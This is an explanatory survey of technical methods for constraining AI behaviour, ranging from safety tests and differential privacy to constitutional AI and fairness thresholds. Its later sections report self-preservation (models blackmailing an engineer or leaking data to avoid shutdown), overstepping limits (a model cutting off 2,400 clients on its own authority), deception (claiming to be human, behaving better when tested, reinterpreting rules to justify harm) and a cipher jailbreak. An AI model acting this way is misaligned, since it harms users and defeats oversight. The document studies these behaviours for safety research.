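K depends on the chosen confidence level and the number of prompts reserved for the test. The researchers made K larger than the test requires because training evaluates the model repeatedly on the same data, so an unsafe model can look safe by chance. After training, they use the reserved prompts to calculate an upper bound on the model's average cost, and return the model only if that bound is low enough.

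The researchers trained three small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, but measured the failure rate only on the smallest, Qwen2-1.5B. They ran the procedure 30 times with 1,000 training examples and a tolerated failure rate of 10%. None of the 30 models broke the limit. If the runs were independent, that is just enough to put the true failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence, but every training set came from the same pool of data. Every candidate also passed its safety test, so this experiment doesn't show how well the test catches a bad model.

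They also trained Llama3.2-3B under five limits on the average cost, from 0 down to a strict −12, with 4,000 prompts set aside for the test. In a single run at each limit, Safe RLHF met the three loosest limits and missed −9 and −12, while the high-confidence version met all five. On 100 other prompts, GPT-4 judged the high-confidence model's response more helpful in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%.

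A more basic objection is that the same cost model scores harm in both training and testing. The guarantee is about the cost model's average score. If the cost model overlooks some kind of harm, a larger test set makes the estimate of that average more precise but doesn't correct the omission. This is a practical concern because Dai and colleagues found errors in their own cost model.

The limit is also harder to interpret than in Safe RLHF, where part of the training made zero the boundary between harmful and harmless responses. The high-confidence version drops that part, so its cost model learns only which of two responses is more harmful. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the model's loss unchanged, so zero need not mark the boundary. A developer would need to use human judgements to check how harmful the responses are at a given average cost.

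The proof also assumes that people will send the deployed model the same kinds of prompts used in the test. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption can fail when users rephrase harmful requests to evade the model's safeguards.

### Regulating a model that someone else trained

A Seldonian algorithm controls training, so it can't help someone who receives a finished model. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for that situation. The user needs an older model whose risk is already acceptable, a record of which of its outputs broke the rule, and the probability that both the old and new models assign to an output. The user doesn't need to know how either model was trained, but a company that sells access to a model may not reveal those probabilities.

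The method limits how much more likely an output can become than it was under the older model. Suppose a medical question has three possible answers, and the third is false.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| New model | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| New model, capped at 1.5 times the older one | 25.8% | 64.5% | 9.7% |

The cap cuts the third answer's probability from 30% to 7.5%, which is 1.5 times 5%, and leaves the other two unchanged. Rescaling the three to add up to 100% gives the last row. A cap of 2 would allow the false answer 12.5% of the time, so a user who tolerates at most 10% would choose the lower cap.

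The user doesn't know which of the new model's answers are false, so the method estimates the risk from the older model's record. It gives each recorded output more weight if the capped model would produce it more often, and adds an allowance for one unseen case with the worst possible result. It starts with a low cap and raises it until the estimated risk would exceed the user's tolerance. When the system is running, it draws outputs from one of the models and randomly rejects some of them, so that the rest follow the capped probabilities. This takes extra computation for each answer but no retraining, and users with different tolerances can share the same two models.

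The guarantee is weaker than a Seldonian one because it covers only the average risk, over both the prompts and the records the user happens to have. A procedure that produced a 5% risk half the time and a 15% risk the other half would satisfy a 10% limit. The proven bound also includes an extra term that is larger when changing a single record can move the cap a lot. The software approximates the weights because the exact ones take too long to calculate.

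So far the evidence comes mostly from outside ethics. In one experiment, a small language model designed sequences that stood in for biological molecules. Without control, the share of unusable designs rose above 80%. The cap held that share near the chosen level, and moderate caps slightly improved the best design found, probably because the system wasted fewer attempts. But those moderate caps allowed failure rates above 60%, far too high for a moral constraint. Prinster and colleagues also used a related method, which filters out doubtful claims, to limit the share of false claims in medical answers from GPT-3.5. They did not test policy control itself on harmful chatbot responses.

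### Limiting what a model reveals about one person

A hospital that trains a model on patient records might worry that someone could extract a patient's details from it. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much any one patient can affect the result. Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes a certain patient. For every set S of possible models, training must satisfy

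P(model in S, with the patient) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without the patient) + δ

and the same must hold with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection and requires more noise. The δ (delta) allows a small departure from the rule, and *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping it well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

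If ε is 0.1, including the patient can multiply the probability of any result by at most 1.11, ignoring δ. That limit rises to 7.4 when ε is 2, about 3,000 when it is 8 and nearly 9 million when it is 16. Developers use values as high as 8 or 16, where the formal guarantee is weak, although real attacks may achieve much less than the limit allows.

This guarantee follows from the way the algorithm trains the model, so unlike the lender's guarantee, it needs no test set and doesn't depend on future data resembling the past. It still holds whatever anyone does with the model afterwards, as long as they don't go back to the private records.

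The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, modifies the training loop in two places. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of records. A gradient is the list of weight changes that would reduce the error on one record fastest. DP-SGD first clips each patient's gradient to a maximum length. If the maximum is 1 and a gradient has length 5, the algorithm divides it by 5. It then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients, in proportion to the maximum length, to hide whether any single patient was in the batch. A separate calculation adds up the privacy loss over all the training steps.

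Large batches reduce the damage from the noise. If the patients' clipped gradients all point the same way, noise with a standard deviation of 1 is a tenth of their sum with ten patients and a thousandth with a thousand.

Clipping and noise affect some groups more than others. Suppose a batch has 950 people from group A, whose gradients have length 1, and 50 from group B, whose gradients have length 4 because the model predicts them badly. If each group's gradients all point in one direction, A's add up to a length of 950 and B's to 200. Clipping each gradient to length 1 leaves A's total unchanged but cuts B's to 50, and the same amount of noise obscures B's total far more than A's. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in *Differential privacy has disparate impact on model accuracy* (2019) that accuracy fell most for underrepresented groups. A developer who adds privacy to a model may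 therefore have to check its fairness again.

### Private language models

Developers can choose among several libraries for private training. Opacus works with PyTorch, TensorFlow Privacy with TensorFlow and JAX Privacy with JAX. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) described Google's JAX Privacy as actively maintained. Clipping requires a separate gradient for each record. Storing all these gradients takes a lot of memory in a large model, so newer code is designed to avoid it. *FlashDP* (2025) reports using about 38% less memory than Opacus on a large version of GPT-2, nearly as little as ordinary training uses.

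The largest openly released language model trained with differential privacy from the start appears to be Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters. At Amazon, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended private training to models with 100 billion trainable parameters in *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy*, but their result concerns speed and memory, not how well such a model performs.

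*VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a training run with an ε of 2. Each of the 100,000 steps used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), for a total of about 53 trillion tokens, which is a very large amount for such a small model. To choose these settings, the team built on *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which models how computing power, privacy and performance trade off.

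The team then gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages to see whether it would reproduce the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some text. The model does worse on benchmarks, with scores given here as percentages.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, trained without privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
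|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The team concludes that privately trained models are about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older data and training recipe rather than from private training.

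VaultGemma's guarantee also applies to each sequence of text rather than to each person. The limit on ε is 2 per sequence and adds up across sequences, so someone whose writing fills seven sequences has an ε of up to 14. The limit adds up in the same way for repeated text, and the team's sampling could include a document up to seven times.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles, then used another model to split the text into claims and check each one against the real Wikipedia article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which had the same mix of training data but is twice the size. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though it was trained before those articles were written. The automated checker often disagreed with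 human annotators about whether an article supported a claim, but in a smaller test the annotators also found more unsupported claims from models fine-tuned with differential privacy than from models fine-tuned without it.

An approach that takes less computation is to start with a model already trained on public text and use private training only for fine-tuning. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does this for a tool that suggests code. The VaultGemma Team warns that this protects only the fine-tuning data, and that the model may already have memorised personal information from its original training.

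Fine-tuning with privacy can also limit how many new facts a model learns. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on articles about AI products that were newer than its original training data. Without privacy, the share of correct claims rose from 32.9% to 37.7%. With privacy, it was 33.8% at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at an ε of 8, so the model had apparently learned almost nothing new. Facts from its original training were largely unaffected.

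The same researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, to find out how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an ε of 13 or less, it failed to learn even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. The dataset was small, which makes the noise matter more than it would in a large corpus. But some loss of rare facts is unavoidable, because differential privacy is meant to keep the model from learning facts that appear in only one person's record.

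## Training agents and language models on moral rewards and written principles

Fairness limits, safety tests and differential privacy all require the developer to express a moral requirement as a number. Many requirements are hard to express this way. For example, nobody has a formula for when frankness becomes cruelty, or for when an assistant should refuse an order from the company that deployed it. Some researchers therefore train a model to apply such requirements on its own, including in situations nobody listed in advance. They either reward the model for acting on a requirement in practice situations, or write the requirement in words and build training data from it.

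Models don't reliably behave this way without such training. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language models in games where the moral choice lost them points. Even when the prompt described the situation in moral terms, the models often failed to follow the moral norm.

### Rewarding a rule or an outcome

One of those games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

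A reinforcement learning agent would normally receive its own points as its reward. Tennant and colleagues replaced this with rewards taken from two traditions in moral philosophy. Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it follows a rule. The rule here was not to defect against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round. Breaking it earned a reward of −3, and any other legal move earned 0. Utilitarianism judges an action by its effect on everyone's welfare, so the second reward was the sum of both players' points. They also tried adding the rule's penalty to the agent's own points. After a round in which the opponent cooperated, the rewards are:

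| Agent's move, opponent's move | Own points | Rule | Total welfare | Own points plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |

The last column is a fixed penalty like the one the lender used. Defecting gains one point but loses three to the penalty. Within a single round, any penalty above one point would make cooperation score higher.

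The agent was Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It trained for 1,000 episodes against an opponent that copied the agent's previous move. The prompt gave the payoffs but labeled the moves "action1" and "action2" and did not name the game, which made it harder for the model to rely on pretraining data about the prisoner's dilemma.

The agent learned to defect when its reward was its own points. With the rule, it avoided defecting against a cooperator almost 100% of the time. It also learned to cooperate in general, although the rule allows defecting against a defector. The welfare reward led to mutual cooperation. With the combined reward, the agent defected about half the time but still avoided breaking the rule. Tennant and colleagues also trained an agent on its own points for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. The agent lost part of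 its selfish strategy during the second phase, and in later tests it played much like agents trained on moral rewards from the start.

### How far the lesson carries over

Tennant and colleagues tested whether the trained models' good behavior carried over to four other two-player games, with new names for the moves and an opponent that played at random. The model trained on the rule followed it in nearly every case.

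The agent trained on total welfare did less well. It cooperated almost unconditionally, even in a game where the highest total requires defection. This may be because, as the table shows, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma raises the total by 2 points whatever the opponent does. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns the same reward as one that works out what is best for both players, so the training data did not distinguish the two.

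Another test suggests that the models' learning was shallow. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the original labels, so that "action1" now meant defect, the models' behaviour changed. The models had partly learned to associate the labels themselves with good and bad moves.

*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 paper, reports that training a language model on purely numerical games, with no moral language, reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive environments with unrelated content. This happened only when the training used repeated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot, and when the game's difficulty matched the model's ability. Two-player games of reciprocity, such as the prisoner's dilemma, did not have this effect.

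Other researchers reward models for how they reason about written dilemmas. In *MoralReason* (2025), rewarding a model for deontological reasoning raised its score for such reasoning on unfamiliar dilemmas from 0.207 to 0.657. The same method worked for utilitarian reasoning, but less well for virtue ethics, which is based on what a person of good character would do and is harder to reduce to a rule or a calculation.

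A developer can also skip the rewards, calculate the right choices in advance and fine-tune the model on them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) does this with GPT-4o, using an economic model of moral behaviour called *homo moralis*. Such an agent gives weight k to what would happen if everyone acted as it does, and weight 1 − k to its own points. In Tennant and colleagues' game, defecting gains the agent 1 point, while universal cooperation gives it 2 points more than universal defection. It therefore cooperates when 2k is greater than 1 − k, that is, when k is above one third.

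All the game-based methods require someone to specify the payoffs. The welfare reward also requires the developer to know what the other player receives. A rule like the one against betraying cooperators is easier to use because it needs only a record of the opponent's last move. But a request for medical advice has no payoffs or fixed set of moves, so most chatbot developers state their requirements in words.

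### Constitutional AI

The best-known method of this kind comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Companies had been training chatbots on tens of thousands of human judgements about which responses were harmful, too many to read and summarise. Bai and colleagues replaced these judgements with a short list of principles that anyone can read.

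The researchers start with a model trained only to be helpful, which therefore complies with harmful requests. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the draft, and it writes a critique saying that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they ask for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the revised answer advises the user not to hack the wifi.

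Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on the answers to 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each round. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model generated the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt. Another language model compares them using a randomly chosen principle, such as preferring the response that a wise, ethical and polite person would be more likely to give. If it assigns the first response a probability of 80%, the researchers record 0.8 as the label. They use these labels to train a preference model, which supplies the reward, like the reward model in RLHF. AI judgements replaced human ones only for harm, so the preference model also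 learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

After conversing with the models, crowdworkers judged the constitutional models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human judgements of harm. The constitutional models also explained their objections, while the older models tended to give evasive answers. However, the comparison favoured the constitutional models because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer an explanation over an evasion, whereas the human judgements used to train the older models came from a period when crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers.

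Adding more principles did not improve the revised answers' harmlessness scores, although the researchers thought it made the answers more varied. Large models did almost as well when they skipped the critique and revised their answers directly. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, so they are poor evidence of why a model changed its answer. Too much reinforcement learning made the models harsh, or led them to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers.

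### Putting the text into the model

In constitutional AI, the principles help produce the training data, but the final model never trains on the principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of its principles directly. OpenAI developed it for its o-series models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave the model prompts together with the relevant part of its safety policy and collected reasoning and answers that referred to the policy. Another model with access to the policy filtered these examples. OpenAI removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples, so the model had to recall the policy to reproduce the reasoning. The filtering model then supplied the reward in a final stage of reinforcement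 learning.

In OpenAI's example, a user uses a simple cipher to ask for payment methods that the police can't trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1, the first o-series model, decodes the request and applies the policy on helping people break the law, then it refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both refusing malicious requests and answering harmless ones that look suspicious. But unlike those models, o1 also reasoned at length before answering, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning the policy.

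Companies also use written principles to shape a model's overall manner and outlook, which is called character training, but they have not published full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including humorous, loving and malicious ones.

Training then has two stages. In the first, a larger model receives the constitution and answers prompts in character, while the smaller model being trained answers the same prompts without it. The researchers train the smaller model to prefer the larger one's answers to its own. In the second stage, the smaller model generates 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as an imagined encyclopedia entry about itself, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then train it on this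 text.

To test whether the character lasts, Maiya and colleagues started conversations with an ordinary reply from the original model and had the trained model continue. A classifier then guessed the persona from the continuation, where a score of 1 means perfect identification.

| Model | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
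| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The trained models also stayed in character more often than models given only prompt instructions, even when a user told them to drop any role-play. Benchmark scores mostly changed little, except for the malicious persona, whose constitution calls for misleading answers.

This is good evidence that training on a short text can change a model's default style. It is weaker evidence about the model's ethics, because a classifier can recognise a loving persona from its tone even if the model would not act well under pressure. The malicious persona also shows that the method works whether the values in the text are good or bad.

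Anthropic's own document has grown from 16 principles in 2022 to about 30,000 words in the version of January 21, 2026, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, calls its own role in training crucial, and lists several Claude models among its contributors. The early principles were mostly instructions for choosing between two answers, while much of the new document is explanation. Two studies from May 2026 tested whether such explanations help.

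### Teaching the reasons

The examples of good behaviour used to train a model can fit more than one principle. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a Llama model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

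Model spec midtraining uses this effect deliberately. Between pre-training and fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a large set of generated documents that discuss its model spec and the reasons behind it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples of good behaviour as usual.

Li and colleagues tested the method on agentic misalignment, a term from earlier research for an AI agent acting unethically to protect itself or its goals. In the test, a model handles a company's email, learns that it may be replaced and could prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data. The model spec in this experiment explained how a fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations with no tools or company emails. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions.

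| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning, based on the first stage of deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The gap depends on how much fine-tuning data the developer has. With up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, fine-tuning alone brought Qwen3-32B close to zero as well. Midtraining reached similar results with about a tenth of the examples. The test situations were new to the models, but the spec addressed self-preservation at length, so the experiment doesn't show that midtraining prevents kinds of harm the spec leaves out.

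Li and colleagues also used the method to compare ways of writing a spec. Some developers favour clear rules, while others prefer to explain the values behind them and rely on the model's judgement. The researchers wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added explanations, and the third instead added detailed subrules of the same total length as the explanations. Both additions reduced harmful actions.

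They differed more on what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own rules to justify doing harm. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases. Subrules lowered the rate to 12% and explanations to 2%. For Qwen3-32B, the rate was 6% with the bare rules, 2% with subrules and 0% with explanations.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report related experiments on Anthropic's own models in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the data meant to make Claude 4 harmless came from ordinary chats. Kutasov and colleagues think that, as a result, models acting as agents with tools fell back on patterns from pre-training, which included science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, harmful behaviour was more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other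 than Claude.

The researchers first tried training on scenarios much like the test. They generated about 10,000 examples in which an assistant could have acted unethically to reach its goal but didn't. This lowered the rate of harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

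However, training so close to the test did not improve the models' results on a separate automated audit that used other kinds of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this dangerous because the developer loses a warning sign while the underlying problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on.

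The researchers also tried a less obvious dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the dilemma is never the AI's own. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result that had taken 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on the wider audit. The most important step in making the data was having Claude rewrite each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. This is the revision step from 2022, with a longer text and a more capable model. Without this step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%.

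Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on generated documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not concern blackmail. Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from question-and-answer chats made from the same material. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. The models were still not fully consistent, since they gave different answers when asked what they thought and when asked what Claude thought.

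Both studies suggest that reasons help a model apply principles in new situations. Kutasov and two colleagues worked on both, so the studies are not independent. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and warn that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

### What other developers can use

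Open Character Training is the easiest of these methods for an outsider to reproduce because Maiya and colleagues released their code, training data and trained models. A developer can also replace their constitutions with others. All three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so this work does not show how the procedure behaves on larger ones.

Li and colleagues released their code for midtraining, and Tennant and colleagues released theirs for moral rewards. Tennant and colleagues ran all their training on one graphics processor with at most 40 gigabytes of memory. Bai and colleagues published their principles, the prompts for critique and revision, and sample responses. OpenAI described deliberative alignment, and Kutasov and colleagues described how they made their advice data, but both used in-house models and training systems. Kutasov and colleagues caution that other organisations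 may get different results because of details they have not documented.

### Auditing models against their constitutions

Outsiders can test a model against a published constitution. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, a 2026 paper, breaks Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. For each rule, an AI auditor invented scenarios designed to make a model break it and played the user for up to 30 turns, with simulated tools where needed. The researchers then checked any apparent violation against the relevant document. Semafor reported the results in March 2026 in *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say*.

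On Anthropic's constitution, the violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On OpenAI's Model Spec, it fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning. With 205 rules, a rate of 2.0% is about four violations, so small differences between recent models mean little, but the fall from about 30 violations to four is much too large to be due to chance.

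The cause is harder to establish because later models differ from Sonnet 4 in many ways besides their special training on the constitution. The researchers say they cannot separate the effect of this training from general improvements, or from the possibility that newer models behave better because they notice they are being tested. One clue is that models did worse on the other company's document. GPT-5.2 broke 15.0% of Anthropic's rules, and Sonnet 4.6 broke 5.6% of the rules in OpenAI's spec. Part of that difference comes from disagreements between the documents, such as whether a model may reveal a developer's confidential instructions.

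Claude models also generated the scenarios and judged the transcripts. If they share a blind spot with the models under test, the audit would miss violations in that area.

The remaining failures often occurred where the constitution's instructions conflict. Under the constitution, Claude should follow the reasonable instructions of the business that deploys it, but never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. When a business assigned the model a human name and job, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes insisted that it was a person. In another scenario, the same model was monitoring a computer network at night and noticed unusual activity. After trying for about three minutes to reach someone, it cut off 2,400 clients because of what turned out to be a routine backup. The constitution's instructions are both to prevent harm and to avoid drastic action on its own authority, and the model wrongly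 put preventing harm first.

### Vague principles and their authors

Critics of constitutions argue that such conflicts are built into the documents. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* gives several examples. Shany finds the treatment of Anthropic's more specific guidelines brief and abstract, and cannot tell what sources they draw on or which of them takes priority. The constitution also leaves open how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic should affect its answers to a researcher investigating the company or a user comparing Claude with its competitors.

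Li and colleagues' results suggest that vague principles can be partly fixed, since both explanations and more detailed subrules improved models' behaviour. But neither determines which of two sound principles should take priority when they conflict. The 2022 method hid this question by picking one principle at random for each comparison. When two principles favour different responses, the preference model learns a blend of the two without anyone having chosen between them.

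Another objection concerns who writes the text. Bai and colleagues said that they had chosen their principles ad hoc for research and that a wider group should develop future ones. Anthropic still decides what its constitution says. As a modest check, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes that Anthropic consult Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's two lead authors, and the latest Claude Opus model before any change, and say publicly if it overrides either. The essay also argues that Anthropic could not easily change the constitution in secret, because later models' training data will include the earlier version and people's discussions of it.

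The main difference from a Seldonian algorithm is the lack of any formal guarantee. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the approach depends on whether a developer can train a model to follow the letter and spirit of a document in situations that nobody foresaw. Tests can only sample situations that somebody has thought of. If a model commits no blackmail in 300 independent runs of a scenario, a developer can be 95% confident that the true rate in that scenario is below 1%, but the result sets no such limit for other scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for agentic misalignment, and Kutasov and colleagues state that this does not guarantee safety elsewhere.

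A developer could still run a Seldonian safety test on such a model, but the guarantee would apply only to a score for how well its responses fit the principles. That score has the same weakness as a cost model's score for harm.

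## Leaving training alone and correcting decisions afterwards

Most of the methods described so far change how a model learns. A rival position is that developers should ignore fairness during training, build the most accurate model they can, and then choose a separate decision threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues worked out this approach for equalized odds and equal opportunity, and it works for demographic parity too.

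The lender's ordinary rule approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%. To equalise approval rates, the lender could raise the threshold to 75% for group A and keep it at 50% for group B. Only the 50 people in A's High band would then qualify. The lender would decide correctly for 73 people in A (45 approved applicants who repay and 28 refused applicants who would have defaulted) and 76 in B, or 149 out of 200 (74.5%). Constrained training reached the same accuracy with equal approval rates because the two methods make identical decisions. Both methods also lose the same amount of accuracy when a 10-point gap in approval rates is allowed.

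The constrained model could do this only because postcodes separated the groups perfectly. If some members of B lived in A's postcode, the model would refuse their Middle-band applications as well. Separate thresholds avoid this mistake, but the lender has to know each applicant's group when making the decision.

### Why equal error rates can require a lottery

Demographic parity asks the lender to match one rate across the groups, while equalized odds asks it to match two. If the lender can only approve whole bands, its options are:

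| Bands approved | Repayers approved in A | Defaulters approved in A | Repayers approved in B | Defaulters approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 67% | 15% | 39% | 4% |
| High and Middle | 94% | 52% | 78% | 26% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No option for A gives the same two rates as any option for B, except approving everyone or no one. A finer score often wouldn't solve this, because moving a threshold changes both rates at once. As the threshold falls, each group's pair of rates traces a curve, and the two curves may not cross at a useful point.

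Hardt and colleagues' solution is to choose at random between two thresholds for some applicants. Suppose the lender approves everyone in the High band, a share a of A's Middle band and a share b of B's. Equalized odds then requires

(45 + 18a)/67 = (18 + 18b)/46 for repayers

(5 + 12a)/33 = (2 + 12b)/54 for defaulters

The solution is to approve about 21% of A's Middle band and 86% of B's. In both groups, the lender then approves 73% of repayers and 23% of defaulters, with an accuracy of 74.7%. Equal opportunity needs no lottery if the score is fine-grained enough, since the lender can adjust each group's threshold until the true positive rates match.

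When the model predicts better for one group than another, equalized odds limits its accuracy for every group to that of the worst-predicted one. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because the lender bears the cost of poor prediction and can reduce it by collecting better information about that group.

### Why a good score may be enough

Hardt and colleagues proved that, with the best possible score, thresholds that use only an applicant's score and group lose nothing compared with training on the full record. Any fair rule that uses full records can be replaced by one that picks a random person with the same group and score as the applicant, then applies the original rule to that person's record. The two people have the same chance of repaying, so the error rates stay the same, but the decision now depends only on score, group and chance.

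Real scores are only approximations, so Hardt and colleagues also proved a bound:

error after correction ≤ error of the best fair rule + 2√2 × d

The value of d is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the share of people above the threshold under the real score and the share under the ideal one. The shares are calculated separately for repayers and defaulters in each group. If d is one percentage point, correction adds at most 2.8 points of error. That limit is almost as much as the lender loses by moving to full parity, so the theorem alone can't show that correction is good enough in practice.

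### Cruz and Hardt's test

To find out, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models for *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. Hardt also co-developed the original method. The study used five datasets from a US Census Bureau survey, on subjects such as income and employment, and a sixth on medical care. It used each census dataset twice, once with four racial groups and once with two, making 11 tasks in all.

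For each task, they trained 50 versions of each of 20 methods, with randomly chosen settings. Four were ordinary models: logistic regression, neural networks, random forests and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The other 16 paired these models with five fairness methods. Two of the five change the data, and the other three, which include both forms of the reductions method, change training.

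Cruz and Hardt wanted to avoid two errors in earlier comparisons, one of which was holding methods to different standards. Researchers usually required post-processing to equalise error rates exactly but allowed other methods to leave a gap. Cruz and Hardt wrote an algorithm that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap, and released it as a Python package called error-parity. Allowing a small gap can also make the lottery unnecessary, as a gap of 5 points did in their example.

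The other error was to compare methods that started from different models. A fairness method built on a strong model can beat thresholds set on a weak one, even if the fairness method itself adds nothing. Cruz and Hardt correct for this by "unprocessing" a model trained for fairness, which means setting each group's threshold to maximise accuracy alone. Suppose the lender has only the constrained model, and its scores still rank A's Middle band above A's Low band. Lowering A's threshold to readmit the Middle band recovers the original rule and its 77.5% accuracy. Researchers can then see how good the underlying scores are and compare models on equal terms.

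For each task, Cruz and Hardt picked the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, without regard to fairness. They then set its thresholds to meet a range of permitted gaps and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on new data. In every task, the resulting model matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within the margin of error.

Finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the model had scored the data, and a developer who wants a different gap between groups can repeat that step without retraining. Exponentiated gradient, the game-based version of the reductions method, took about ten times as long to train as gradient boosting alone. Not every training constraint is that slow, since FairGBM added little time.

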